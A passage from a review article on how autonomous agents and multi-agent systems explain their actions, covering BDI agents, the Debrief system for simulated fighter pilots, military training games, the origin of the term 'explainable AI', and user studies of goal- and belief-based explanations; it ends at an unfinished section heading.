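# Explanation in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems: design approaches from the 1990s to 2019

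## What agents are and what it means to explain them

Explanation in autonomous agents is the study of how programs and robots that choose their own actions can tell people why they chose them. It is part of artificial intelligence and draws heavily on psychology and philosophy. Researchers began building agents that explain themselves in the early 1990s, and by 2019 they had tried at least seven quite different designs.

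An agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gives a more exact definition based on four properties. An agent is autonomous, meaning that it runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, exchanging messages with other agents and perhaps with people. It is reactive, responding in time to changes around it, and pro-active, taking the initiative towards its goals. Pro-activeness is the main reason agents need explaining. Unlike a pocket calculator, an agent may do something that nobody has just asked for, and the person watching has to work out why.

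A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in the same environment and affect one another, usually without central control. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for the landing order, wind, coordination and flight-path checks, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. A controller who wanted to know why a certain flight would land third would have needed information from more than one agent.

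### The belief-desire-intention agent

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture recurs throughout this literature. A BDI agent has explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has committed to). The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions play a distinct role in practical reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

Rao and Georgeff reached the same three components from engineering needs. A single sensor reading never covers the whole situation, so the program has to store and update information, which forms its beliefs. It also needs a record of its objectives, which may conflict. Less obviously, it needs intentions, because the world may change while it is carrying out a plan. Classical decision theory requires a new calculation after every change, and the world may change again before that calculation ends. An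 ordinary computer program runs to the end regardless of changes. An agent that stores its current plan as an intention can keep to that plan and reconsider only when something important happens.

The program that runs a BDI agent repeats a cycle, which De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan reduce to four operations in *BDI Agent Architectures*: update the queue of events, update the beliefs, select plans for the new events, and execute one step of an intention. The programmer supplies a library of plan-rules, each with a trigger (the event it responds to), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the rule to apply) and a list of steps.

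Imagine a delivery robot in an office building, with three plan-rules:

- Deliver. Trigger: a request to take a parcel to a room upstairs. Context: the parcel is on board. Steps: get to the second floor, drive to the room, release the parcel.
- Lift. Trigger: the goal of getting to the second floor. Context: the lift is working. Steps: drive to the lift, ride up.
- Ramp. Trigger: the goal of getting to the second floor. Context: the lift is not working and the ramp is clear. Steps: drive to the ramp, drive up.

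A request arrives and enters the event queue. The robot's current beliefs are that the parcel is on board, the lift is working and the ramp is clear. The Deliver rule matches, so its plan becomes the root of a new intention. The first cycle ends when the plan's first step, the goal of getting to the second floor, enters the queue as a new event.

At the start of the second cycle, the robot receives a message from the building's network that the lift has broken down, and it updates its belief about the lift. Two rules, Lift and Ramp, apply to the goal of getting upstairs. Lift's context condition now fails and Ramp's holds, so the Ramp plan goes on top of the Deliver plan in the same intention, and the robot turns towards the ramp. It carries out the remaining steps in later cycles. The interpreter that Rao and Georgeff describe drops the goal and the intention once the parcel is in the room,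 or if delivery becomes impossible.

Suppose someone sees the robot go past and asks why it didn't use the lift. The robot can answer from its memory, which holds the goal, the belief about the lift and the rule that connected them. Which of these it should mention depends on the question. The goal of delivering the parcel would have been the same on either route, so only the belief about the lift can explain the choice. An explanation of why an agent did one thing rather than a named alternative is called contrastive.

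A system can behave as if it had beliefs and goals without storing them separately, but Rao and Georgeff recommended separate storage, partly because it helps the system communicate with people or other agents. Intentions also matter to such communication. The OASIS agent that set the landing order kept to it until all the aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer meet its assigned time. A change of wind alone did not make the agent reconsider. An explanation of why the order stayed the same after the wind changed has to cite that commitment, because the agent's beliefs and goals alone might have favoured a different order.

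Not every agent offers such material. In *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2023) distinguish deliberative agents, which reason over a model of the world, from reactive agents, which respond directly to sensor input, and from hybrids of the two. Many reactive agents learn a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action for every state it can be in. A robot with such a policy might also take the ramp, but its memory would contain no entry about a broken lift. A designer who wanted the robot to give the broken lift as its reason would have to build that explanation by other means.

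### Why people explain machines by beliefs and goals

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Viewers described the shapes as if they were people, with intentions, emotions and personality traits. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of social science research on explanation, Miller (2017) takes the experiment as evidence that people will expect machines to explain themselves in the same terms.

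The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a thing as having beliefs and desires, assuming that it acts sensibly on them, and predicting its behavior on that basis. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is coherently treated as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes that we want it to. People don't normally describe switches this way because the mechanism is simple enough to describe directly. But even someone with a complete technical description of a computer would not use it to explain why a menu opened after a mouse click. The intentional stance is useful when it gives a shorter description than the alternatives, and on this view an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the stance.

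This argument shows that it is convenient to attribute beliefs to a machine, but not that the machine contains anything like a belief. In the delivery robot, the belief about the lift is a database entry that the program used to select the plan. For a robot with a learned policy, saying "it thinks the lift is broken" might predict the behaviour just as well without corresponding to anything in the program. Miller similarly says that everyday talk of people's beliefs and desires describes how we think we think, and may not name the true causes of what we do.

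The psychologist Bertram Malle modelled in more detail how people explain behaviour, and Miller judges his model the most complete of its kind. People first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They explain unintentional behaviour by just giving causes, such as that the robot slid because the floor was wet. They explain intentional behaviour in three ways.

A reason explanation cites the beliefs, desires or values on which someone acted, as when a bystander says that the robot took the ramp because it wanted to deliver the parcel and knew that the lift was out. Other explanations cite what shaped those reasons, such as personality, culture or unconscious motives, which Malle calls the causal history of reasons. Miller counts as a machine equivalent the fact that a planning program always minimises cost, since this is a fixed trait of the program and is not decided anew in each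 case. Enabling factors explain how an action succeeded, for example that the robot got upstairs because someone had left the ramp clear. The beliefs and desires of a BDI agent can be cited almost directly as reasons, which is a large part of why designers of explanations adopted such agents.

In a later study, *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain what vehicles did in 14 driving scenarios, and had 356 people rate such explanations for complexity, quality and trustworthiness. People explained the vehicles' behavior by its purpose, as they would a human driver's. The surveys measured what people say and prefer, not whether a purpose is the right account of what went on inside the car.

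The habit continues when the machine gives no explanation. *Explainable Agents and Robots*, a systematic review of the field by Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), points out that users then make up their own, which may not match the agent's actual state. Someone who sees the robot pass a lift might conclude that it cannot use lifts, and plan around a limitation that does not exist.

### Explanation and its neighbours

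Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Several other terms have similar meanings, and the delivery robot example helps distinguish them.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An explicit answer to a why-question | The robot tells a bystander that it took the ramp because the lift is out of order |
| Transparency | The degree to which a person can see an agent's state, reasoning and expected results, whether or not they ask | A screen on its side always shows the route, the lift's status and the expected arrival time |
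| Interpretability | The degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, by whatever means | An engineer reads the three rules and works out the choice unaided |
| Legibility | The ease with which an observer can infer the agent's goal from its movements | It steers towards the ramp early, so that people see where it is heading |
| Explicable behaviour | Behaviour that matches what the observer expected, so that no explanation is needed | It takes the corridor that staff expect, although another is slightly shorter |
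| Justification | Reasons why a decision is good, whether or not they produced it | It tells the bystander that ramps are gentler on fragile parcels, which none of its rules mentions |

The row on justification illustrates a problem that recurs throughout the subject. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the action. The remark about fragile parcels does not, though it may be true, sensible and welcome to the listener.

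Researchers use "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, sorted 32 papers on robots and other embodied agents by the words in their titles. Twelve used some form of "transparency" and nine some form of "explainability", including two that used both. One group used "transparency" to mean the descriptive quality of an interface. Another, working on robots that learn from a teacher, used it to mean showing the teacher what the robot did not yet know. Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing. Comparing results about "transparency" therefore requires checking what each study meant by it, because participants in one may have seen a display and those in another may have been given a spoken reason.

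### Generating, communicating and receiving an explanation

Finding the cause of an action is only part of explaining it. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications and described explanation as an interaction between people. Listeners usually have an alternative to the action in mind, even when they do not state it. They expect to hear one or two of the many contributing causes, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A good explainer also considers what the listener already believes.

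*Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance* (Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues, 2018) divides explanation into three phases. In generation, the system works out why the action occurred, which for the delivery robot means retrieving the goal, the belief and the rule. In communication, it chooses what to pass on and in what form, such as a sentence, a picture, a light or a movement. Reception is how the listener interprets the explanation, which researchers usually have to study with human participants.

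Anjomshoae and colleagues break these phases into nine smaller steps and add a loop from the last back to the first, because one message is often not enough. Suppose the robot says that the lift is out of order, but the listener rode in it a minute ago and does not believe the robot. The robot has retrieved the belief that led it to choose its plan and has expressed it clearly, but the explanation fails at reception. To repair it, the robot would have to go back and give the source of its belief, the message from the building's network. To do this, the robot needs some record of what the listener knows, which the reviewers recommend that agents keep and update.

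The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s did the first phase well but neglected the others. They applied large sets of if-then rules that their builders had drawn from specialists. MYCIN, which advised on infectious diseases, answered a doctor's specific questions about a decision by displaying the rules it had used. Such traces were accurate but satisfied few users. A rule links a finding to a conclusion without giving the medical reason for the link, and a chain of rules follows the program's order of work, which is seldom the order in which a doctor would question the decision. Miller cites later work that found users lose trust when they cannot understand a trace. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg went further in *Explainable AI* (2017), arguing that the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of what counts as a good explanation for everyone else, and that designers should test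 explanations with studies of human behaviour.

### The literature up to 2019

Anjomshoae and colleagues provide the best available evidence of how far the field had followed that advice. They collected 303 papers through four search services and kept 62. A paper had to present original work on agents or robots that pursue goals, which excluded the much larger literature on explaining the outputs of machine-learning classifiers. The agent also had to communicate its explanation explicitly, which excluded explicable planning, where a robot chooses the plan that people expect.

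Of the 62 papers, 2 appeared in 2009 and 18 in 2018. Growth was uneven, with only one paper in 2014 and almost half of the total in 2017 and 2018. The reviewers suggest that general interest in explainable AI and debate over a "right to explanation" in European data protection law may account for the rise. Robots working alongside people were the most common application (29%), followed by robot navigation (20%) and games (17%).

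Of the 62 papers, 22 stated no method for generating explanations, and 18 used an ad hoc method that suited only their own problem. BDI was the most common named architecture, with 9 papers, and no other had more than 3. Thirty-nine papers used no theory of explanation from psychology or any other social science. Those that did mostly used everyday belief-desire psychology or the closely related theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others.

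59% of the papers included a user study, 9% relied on computed measures, and 32% had no evaluation. The user studies mostly involved simple scenarios. Only 16% of the papers adapted the explanation to the person receiving it, although both reviewers and authors said this was needed. In nearly every paper, agents explained themselves to people, and very few papers dealt with agents explaining themselves to other agents.

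These numbers reflect only what authors reported, and some studies may have used a method that their papers don't state. The numbers also depend on one set of search terms. But Wallkötter and colleagues, who searched a different database and narrowed 263 papers to 32, also found rising interest and no settled vocabulary. The safest conclusion is that by 2019 the field had many prototypes but few results that one group could adopt from another.

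Both reviews have a larger gap in that they omit all work from the 1990s, including Debrief, a system that replayed an agent's past decisions to find the reasons for them. Anjomshoae and colleagues included only papers from 2008 on, and Wallkötter and colleagues started in 2009. Sado and colleagues, writing later, limited their search to 2016 to 2020. By 2019, some of the most fully worked-out mechanisms were more than twenty years old, but anyone who relied on these surveys would conclude that explainable agents were about a decade old. An account of the earlier work has to draw on the original papers.

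Kampik (2019), in *Call for Papers*, announced the first International Workshop on Explainable, Transparent Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (EXTRAAMAS), which aimed to establish common ground for research on explainable agents, robots and multi-agent systems. The workshop took place in Montreal on 13 and 14 May 2019, alongside the conference where the systematic review appeared, and three of the review's four authors were among its chairs. The proceedings, Calvaresi, Najjar and colleagues (2019), *Explainable, Transparent Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, contain 12 of the 23 submitted papers.

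Most of what researchers built in these decades follows one of seven designs. An agent can replay a past decision under altered conditions to find out what mattered, or it can report the beliefs and goals behind an action. A separate program can observe agents and draw a causal map, a graph whose arrows show that one event or concept promotes or hinders another. Some researchers designed formal languages for stating, querying and exchanging explanations. Others had the agent correct the listener's mistaken picture of the task until the agent's plan made sense. A sixth group worked on explaining agents that follow policies computed or learned from rewards, and a seventh studied what teammates need to know while they work together.

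These designs differ on four unresolved questions. The first is whether an explanation must come from whatever caused the action or can be a plausible account from elsewhere. The second is whether explanations lead people to trust an agent as much as its reliability warrants, and no more. The third is whether explanations of single agents can ever be combined to explain a group. The fourth, a practical one, is whether explanations help a person oversee an agent by following, questioning, correcting and stopping it.

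## Replaying a past decision to find its reasons

The delivery robot could find out by experiment why it took the ramp, without anyone having to read its rules. It would go back to the moment of choice, change its belief about the lift from "broken" to "working", and run its decision program again. If it now chose the lift, that belief had made the difference. If it instead changed the parcel's weight and still chose the ramp, the weight had not affected the decision.

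*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes how Debrief used this method to explain the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a program that acted as a fighter pilot in military simulations. TacAir-Soar was written in Soar, an architecture for intelligent agents that is also a theory of human cognition. A Soar program represents its situation as a state, a set of attributes with values. It uses if-then rules to choose an operator, which may be an outward action or a step of reasoning.

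People who used simulated pilots for training or testing tactics needed to know that these pilots behaved as human pilots would. They could not tell this just by watching, because the simulated pilots' behaviour depended on how they assessed the situation and on goals that changed from moment to moment. A trace of the rules would have helped little, because a typical run involved over 6,000 rule firings. Some designers of expert systems had improved the systems' explanations by explicitly writing out the specialist's knowledge and strategies. Johnson thought this would be hard to do for a simulated pilot that had to perceive, plan and work out other pilots' plans in real time, especially as researchers were still studying how to represent such strategies.

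Debrief explains a decision by experimenting on the same program that made it, so no one has to write and update a second body of knowledge for explanation. If changing a factor changes the outcome, the decision depended on that factor. The tests change the situation but not the program's rules, which keeps programming details out of the explanation.

### How Debrief works

During the mission, Debrief keeps an episodic memory, a record of particular events and the situations in which they happened. Whenever the pilot applies an operator that a programmer has marked as explainable, Debrief records the event and every attribute that has changed since the previous event. The programmer must list the relevant attributes in advance, but does not have to say how the pilot uses them.

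After the mission, the user reads a summary of events, selects one and picks a type of question. Debrief rebuilds the state at that moment from the stored changes. It then copies the state into a simulation cut off from the aircraft's sensors and controls, and runs the pilot's rules to check that they produce the same choice. The choice may differ because Debrief saves the state only after the pilot has selected the operator, and the operator may already have changed something. In that case, Debrief also retrieves the state just before and looks for a combination of the two that reproduces the original choice.

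Next, Debrief removes attributes from the state one at a time and reruns the decision. An attribute is significant if the pilot chooses differently without it. If the attribute is an object, such as another aircraft, Debrief tests that object's attributes in the same way. It also records what the pilot did instead and which conditions led to that alternative, so the user can learn what would have happened in a slightly different situation.

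When Debrief removes an attribute from the state, the pilot often infers it again from what remains, so Debrief has to check for this. It also has to allow for intermediate steps, so when the question is about an action, the simulation can run through any number of perceptions and conclusions before it stops at the first action the pilot selects.

### The decision to use weapons

In Johnson's example, a fighter on patrol detects an unknown aircraft, or "bogey", on its radar. An E-2C surveillance aircraft confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes its patrol. A user then asks why the pilot started using its weapons.

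Debrief recalls the operator, Employ-Weapons, and the state in which the pilot chose it. When Debrief replays the state unaltered, the pilot chooses Employ-Weapons again. Debrief then needs seven simulations of altered states, two to establish that the bogey matters and five to determine which of its attributes matter. The relevant conditions include that the pilot knew the bogey was hostile, had chosen an interception path and had satisfied the rules of engagement, which set out when a fighter may attack. Debrief also names an action the pilot might have taken in slightly different circumstances, flying towards the bogey to reduce the distance.

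The user can then ask why the pilot believed that it had satisfied the rules of engagement. Debrief finds the most recent earlier state in which that belief arose and tests whether the operator in use at that point produced it. It answers that the bogey was hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically, and that the E-2C had confirmed the identification. Designers of BDI agents later objected that Debrief infers beliefs that an agent could read directly from its memory.

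Debrief needed only seven simulations, even though the state has many attributes, because of chunking, Soar's learning mechanism. When a Soar program solves a subproblem, it saves the result as a new rule, called a chunk, whose conditions are the parts of the situation that the result depended on. The first rerun of the weapons decision produces a chunk under which Employ-Weapons applies whenever the bogey is hostile, the rules of engagement are satisfied and a few other conditions hold. If Debrief then removes an irrelevant attribute, such as the amount of fuel, the chunk still matches and supplies the answer without a simulation. If Debrief removes the bogey's hostility, the chunk no longer matches and Debrief has to run a simulation. Almost every simulation therefore identifies a significant attribute.

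Debrief has to discover the chunk's conditions by trial. Reading them directly from the chunk would be simpler, but Soar deliberately prevents programs from inspecting their own rules, because people have similar trouble examining their own memory processes.

Debrief can reuse the chunks to answer later questions. If the user asks about a second use of weapons in similar circumstances, Debrief has to simulate only what is different. Johnson did not measure how much this saves from one mission to the next, leaving that for future experiments.

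Johnson maintained that Debrief's method was not specific to Soar, but the developers of a later system considered Debrief unsuitable for other kinds of agent because it relied on chunking. Both have a point, since any program that can save its state and rerun offline can repeat a decision with one attribute missing. Without chunks, however, it would need a separate run for each attribute it tested.

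### What the pilots' reactions could show

The 1994 version of Debrief had over 1,700 rules and added between 500 and 1,000 chunks in a typical session. It could describe or explain 66 types of event in engagements between one fighter and one or two opponents, using a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases.

US Naval Reserve fighter pilots took part in formative evaluations, which are meant to improve a design during development. Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for validating the simulated pilot and building confidence in it. The evaluators often wanted to challenge statements in the explanations, so Johnson added questions about beliefs. The system's clumsy English did not bother them much. But Johnson gives no number of pilots, no scores and no comparison with people who watched the same missions without explanations. The evaluations could not show that the explanations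 helped anyone find a fault, or that the added confidence was justified.

A later experiment with TacAir-Soar comes closer to testing this, although it used a different explainer. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006), in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, criticised Debrief for being tightly coupled to the agent and for hindering its performance. They give no measurement of the slowdown, and since Debrief reran decisions only after the mission, any slowdown in flight would have come from recording. They built a separate program that reconstructed the simulated pilot's reasons from its log and knowledge of its design. Six software testers and six engineers who programmed such agents judged whether the pilot had behaved correctly in three recorded missions. It behaved correctly in one, chose the wrong missile in another, and began the interception too early in the third.

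Six participants used a display with explanations and six used a reduced one. Most people in both groups noticed errors that were visible in the aircraft's behaviour. Errors were much harder to see when the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reasons. Most of the participants with explanations detected errors more consistently, which supports the original argument for explaining simulated pilots. However, the groups were very small, and the fuller display also showed the enemy's range and bearing, so explanations may not account for the whole difference.

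### Reasons that the method misses

Debrief can miss a reason when that reason is the absence of something. For example, a pilot might fire partly because no friendly aircraft is in the way. The state may contain no entry about friendly aircraft, so Debrief has nothing to remove. Chunking does not reliably help, because Soar cannot always trace a result back through a condition that requires something to be absent. Johnson's remedy is to store absence as an explicit value, such as "unknown", which Debrief can test like any other, but programmers have to foresee which absences will matter.

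A decision with more reasons than it needed causes a different problem. In Johnson's example, the pilot needed both the electronic identification and the E-2C's confirmation. Imagine a looser rule under which either is enough, and a mission in which the pilot has both:

| Information in the rerun | Does the pilot fire? |
|---|---|
| Electronic identification and E-2C confirmation | Yes |
| E-2C confirmation only | Yes |
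| Electronic identification only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Debrief removes one attribute at a time, so it never tests the case in the last row, where both the electronic identification and the confirmation are missing. Removing either one alone does not change the decision, so Debrief would count both as insignificant. Its explanation would leave out the evidence that the bogey was an enemy, although the pilot would not have fired without any such evidence. The test can show that a factor was necessary in the circumstances, but a factor that fails it may still have been one of the reasons.

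Removing attributes in combination would solve this, but it could require many more reruns. A state with 20 attributes allows 20 single removals, 190 pairs and 1,048,575 combinations in all. Testing every pair is feasible and would catch the example above, but it would miss a decision with three sufficient reasons. The number of combinations grows further when several agents influence one another and a rerun has to simulate all of them.

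### Explanation in military training

Ten years after Debrief, a University of Southern California team and a commercial game developer added explanations to Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*). The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a town by giving orders to platoons. The program breaks each order into smaller tasks. For example, when a platoon is ordered to clear a building, one squad secures the perimeter and the others assault the building floor by floor and room by room. Because there were so many steps between order and action, players could come to feel that their orders had no effect, or blame the program for their own mistakes.

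The game recorded shots, units and tasks in a log of thousands or tens of thousands of entries. In the after-action review, the discussion that armies hold after an exercise, the player could replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose from five questions. The questions covered the platoon's mission, the mission's status, how the platoon was organised, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left. The program answered by filling in sentence templates from the log. Debrief influenced the design, but the new system did not rerun decisions.

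None of the five questions is a "why" question. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledged that their system could not tell a player why a platoon should secure the perimeter before the assault, because the program contained the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Rerunning the decision could have shown that the platoon waited because the perimeter was not yet secure, but no experiment on a program can recover a purpose that exists only in its designers' heads. The team's preferred solution was to have a planner derive the soldiers' behaviour from basic principles, so that actions and explanations would come from the same source.

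Early versions also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed this feature, partly to keep players' attention on platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. Explanations that expose such faults in a simulation are useful to developers, even if students are better off without them. In a 2003 Army evaluation, 60% of the soldiers thought the game had high training value, but the results did not cover the explanations.

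The university team then connected a new explanation system to two simulators, Full Spectrum Command and the Army's OneSAF. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* (Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, 2005) reports that the system still could not answer any why-questions. In OneSAF, a team throws a grenade into a room before entering, to suppress enemy fire, but the program stored the throw only as a step in a procedure, without its purpose. Full Spectrum Command once created a task and updated it four times within 0.002 seconds while setting it up, and anyone reading the log literally would think a soldier kept changing his mind. Gomboc and colleagues concluded that designers should plan for explanation from the start, because adding it afterwards means extensive rebuilding.

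In *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) describe a system that answers some why-questions. In their simulation, a student playing an Army captain tries to persuade a virtual doctor to move a clinic. In the sample conversation, the captain admits that an attack is coming and the doctor refuses to move. Afterwards the student can ask the doctor why the negotiation failed, and learns that the doctor no longer trusted the captain. By asking another question, the student learns that the captain had committed to something the doctor did not want.

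These answers took manual work. Hundreds of rules governed the doctor's conversation and reasoning, and the team linked only those concerning trust to English paraphrases of single reasoning steps. The doctor's physical actions were easier to explain because the simulation already stored their preconditions and effects. For simulations that store only procedures, Core and colleagues recommended writing a separate description of the behaviour by hand, but warned that the explanations may become inaccurate unless someone updates the description whenever the program changes. Debrief avoids this problem because it always tests the program itself. Core and colleagues had not yet evaluated their own system with students.

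### Where the name "explainable AI" came from

Core and colleagues credit the 2004 paper on Full Spectrum Command with coining "explainable artificial intelligence". Michael van Lent co-wrote both papers, but two surveys, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), also trace the term or its abbreviation, XAI, to the 2004 paper. Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, quotes that paper as the earliest use. The term originally referred to a system that summarised a game, marked its key events and answered questions about simulated soldiers.

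According to both surveys, the term became popular only after DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it for a funding program that began in May 2017. The program mainly concerned models that learn from data. Gunning and Aha (2019) write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that give people effective explanations and the team was interested in the psychology of explanation. Half of the program covered data analysis. The other half, which was close to Johnson's work, covered autonomous systems that explain their behaviour in an after-action review, so that an operator can decide which tasks to give them next.

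## Explaining actions by the agent's beliefs and goals

A BDI agent stores the beliefs and goals it uses to choose its actions, so it can look up its reasons, whereas Debrief had to infer an agent's reasons by experiment. Maaike Harbers, Karel van den Bosch, John-Jules Meyer and Joost Broekens developed explanations of this kind for virtual characters in training simulations. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (2010), Harbers, Broekens and colleagues argued that the model that generates a character's behaviour should also be used to explain it.

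A virtual firefighter searching the basement of a burning house may be following an order from the trainee who commands the crew, or acting on its own initiative. The search looks the same on the screen either way, but a trainee who did not order it may not know where the firefighter is and could put it in danger with the next order. A program that stores the goal and belief behind the search can give the right reason, while an explanation that only fits the behaviour could give either one.

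Sado and colleagues describe a method in which the agent logs its actions and mental states, and an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from the log when someone asks for an explanation. Harbers and colleagues think the agent's model does not have to resemble human reasoning as long as it produces useful explanations. But it must contain whatever the explanations will mention, even if the agent could act without it.

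### A firefighter's goal hierarchy

The designer begins with a goal hierarchy, a tree that has the agent's main task at the top, subgoals below it and actions at the ends of the branches. A goal or action may have a condition, which is a belief that the agent must hold before adopting it. A small hierarchy for a firefighter might look like this:

- Handle the incident (*if*)
  - Call an ambulance. Condition: someone is hurt.
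  - Put out the fire (*seq*). Condition: the house is burning.
    - Get ready to enter (*all*). Condition: the fire is indoors.
      - Put on breathing apparatus. Condition: there is smoke.
      - Unroll the hose. Condition: the hose is still on the engine.
    - Go inside. Condition: the crew is ready.
    - Spray the fire (*one*). Condition: the fire is within reach.
      - Use water. Condition: the hydrant works.
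      - Use foam. Condition: the hydrant does not work.

The word in brackets gives the relation between a goal and the items directly below it. With *all*, the agent must achieve every item, in any order. With *seq*, it must achieve them in the order listed. With *one*, it must achieve exactly one of them. With *if*, it achieves an item only when the condition holds. Each action takes its type from the relation above it, so using foam is a "one" action and calling an ambulance is an "if" action.

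If a trainee asks why the firefighter put on breathing apparatus, the hierarchy offers five short answers:

| Type | What it cites | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| G+1 | The goal directly above the action | I wanted to get ready to enter |
| G+2 | The goal two levels above | I wanted to put out the fire |
| B+1 | The condition of the action | There was smoke |
| B+2 | The condition of the goal above the action | The fire was indoors |
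| Gnext | The goal or action that follows | I was about to go inside |

All five answers come from the structure that produced the action. A real hierarchy is larger, and listing every belief and goal up to the top would make the useful ones hard to find, so the designer has to decide which to include.

### What instructors, novices and cooks preferred

Harbers and colleagues report three studies of that choice. In the first, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played a 20-minute scenario about a fire aboard a ship, then explained 12 of the characters' actions in the way they thought most useful for trainees. Of their 88 explanations, 62 had one element and 26 had two. The researchers classed every element as a belief (52) or a goal (62). The instructors then chose the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each action: G+1, G+2, B+1 or B+2.

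In the second study, 20 people who knew nothing about firefighting made similar choices for 16 actions of a leading firefighter at a house fire, with Gnext replacing B+2 among the options. The third study was about making pancakes, because people who know how are easy to find. Thirty people who could make pancakes rated the usefulness of explanations of a virtual cook's actions on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated only one type of explanation, with ten people each for parent goals (G+1), beliefs (B+1) and next goals.

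The table compares the parent goal with the belief directly above the action. The percentages leave out the other options.

| Action type | Navy instructors, choosing goal / belief | Novices, choosing goal / belief | Cooks, mean rating of goal / belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% / 13% | 25% / 50% | 3.2 / 2.5 |
| Seq | 51% / 28% | 43% / 34% | 2.9 / 2.8 |
| One | Not included | 8% / 85% | 3.0 / 2.4 |
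| If | Not included | 2% / 97% | Not included |

The novices strongly preferred beliefs for "one" and "if" actions, while the instructors and cooks leaned towards goals. Harbers and colleagues suggest that expertise may explain the difference. An observer can often guess a goal from the action and the setting, but a belief depends more on what the agent has noticed, so the novices may have learned more from beliefs. The experts may have been thinking of the wider task, or may not have realised how easily trainees can guess the goals.

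The studies differed in too many other ways to settle the question. The instructors judged no "one" or "if" actions, the types for which novices most favoured beliefs. If we count only "all" and "seq" actions, the novices chose one of the two goals above the action about 48% of the time and the belief 43%, while the instructors chose goals about 75% of the time and beliefs 25%. The remaining gap is far smaller than one based on the novices' 97%, and the two groups also had different tasks and options. The cooks did judge "one" actions and rated goals higher, but no cook compared a goal with a belief, and each average came from only ten people.

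The studies' findings are more consistent on the length of explanations. When the cooks marked the parts of the hierarchy they would use themselves, they chose an average of 1.7 elements per action, often a belief and a goal. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues concluded from the pancake study that the parent goal was slightly better on average, but that every action seemed to need at least one more element.

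The resulting guideline was to explain an action by giving its parent goal and the belief directly above the action, with two exceptions. For a "one" action, the agent should cite the goal above the parent goal, because the parent goal is hardly informative. For example, if someone asks why the firefighter used foam, the agent should cite the goal of putting out the fire rather than answer "because I wanted to spray the fire". For an "all" action whose parent goal is one step in a sequence, the agent should add the next step: "There was smoke, I wanted to get ready to enter, and I was about to go inside."

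All three studies measured preferences. None tested whether the explanations taught anyone anything, though Harbers later studied understanding in an experiment on human-agent teamwork.

A much larger survey supports the main guideline. In 2024 Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, had 468 people in the UK rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. Each person saw seven explanations that gave a belief, seven that gave a goal, seven that gave both and seven that only restated the action, so each type could score from 7 to 49. The median was 42 for belief and goal together, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restatements, and the difference between beliefs and goals was not statistically significant. But some people rated every explanation highly, even restatements. When the researchers allowed for this by subtracting each person's score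 for restatements, beliefs had a small but statistically significant lead over goals, with medians of 16 and 14. The survey measured only how useful the explanations seemed.

### Children and their parents

The listener's age may matter as well as expertise. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) worked with 19 children and 19 adults at a camp for children with type 1 diabetes. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to support a fictional boy named Jimmy, and offered two explanations for each. For example, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was low. One explanation cited a belief, that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the other cited a goal, to teach him how to cope.

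Children and adults both preferred explanations that gave the robot's goal. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median adult for seven, a small but statistically significant difference. Adults may care more about the purpose of teaching, or children may be more eager to see things from a robot's point of view, but the experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

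The children had diabetes and the adults were their parents, so everyone knew the subject well. Their preference for goal-based explanations fits the suggestion that experts prefer these and novices prefer belief-based ones. But Kaptein and colleagues included no group that was new to diabetes, so the experiment cannot show that expertise caused this preference.

### Explaining by what the agent values

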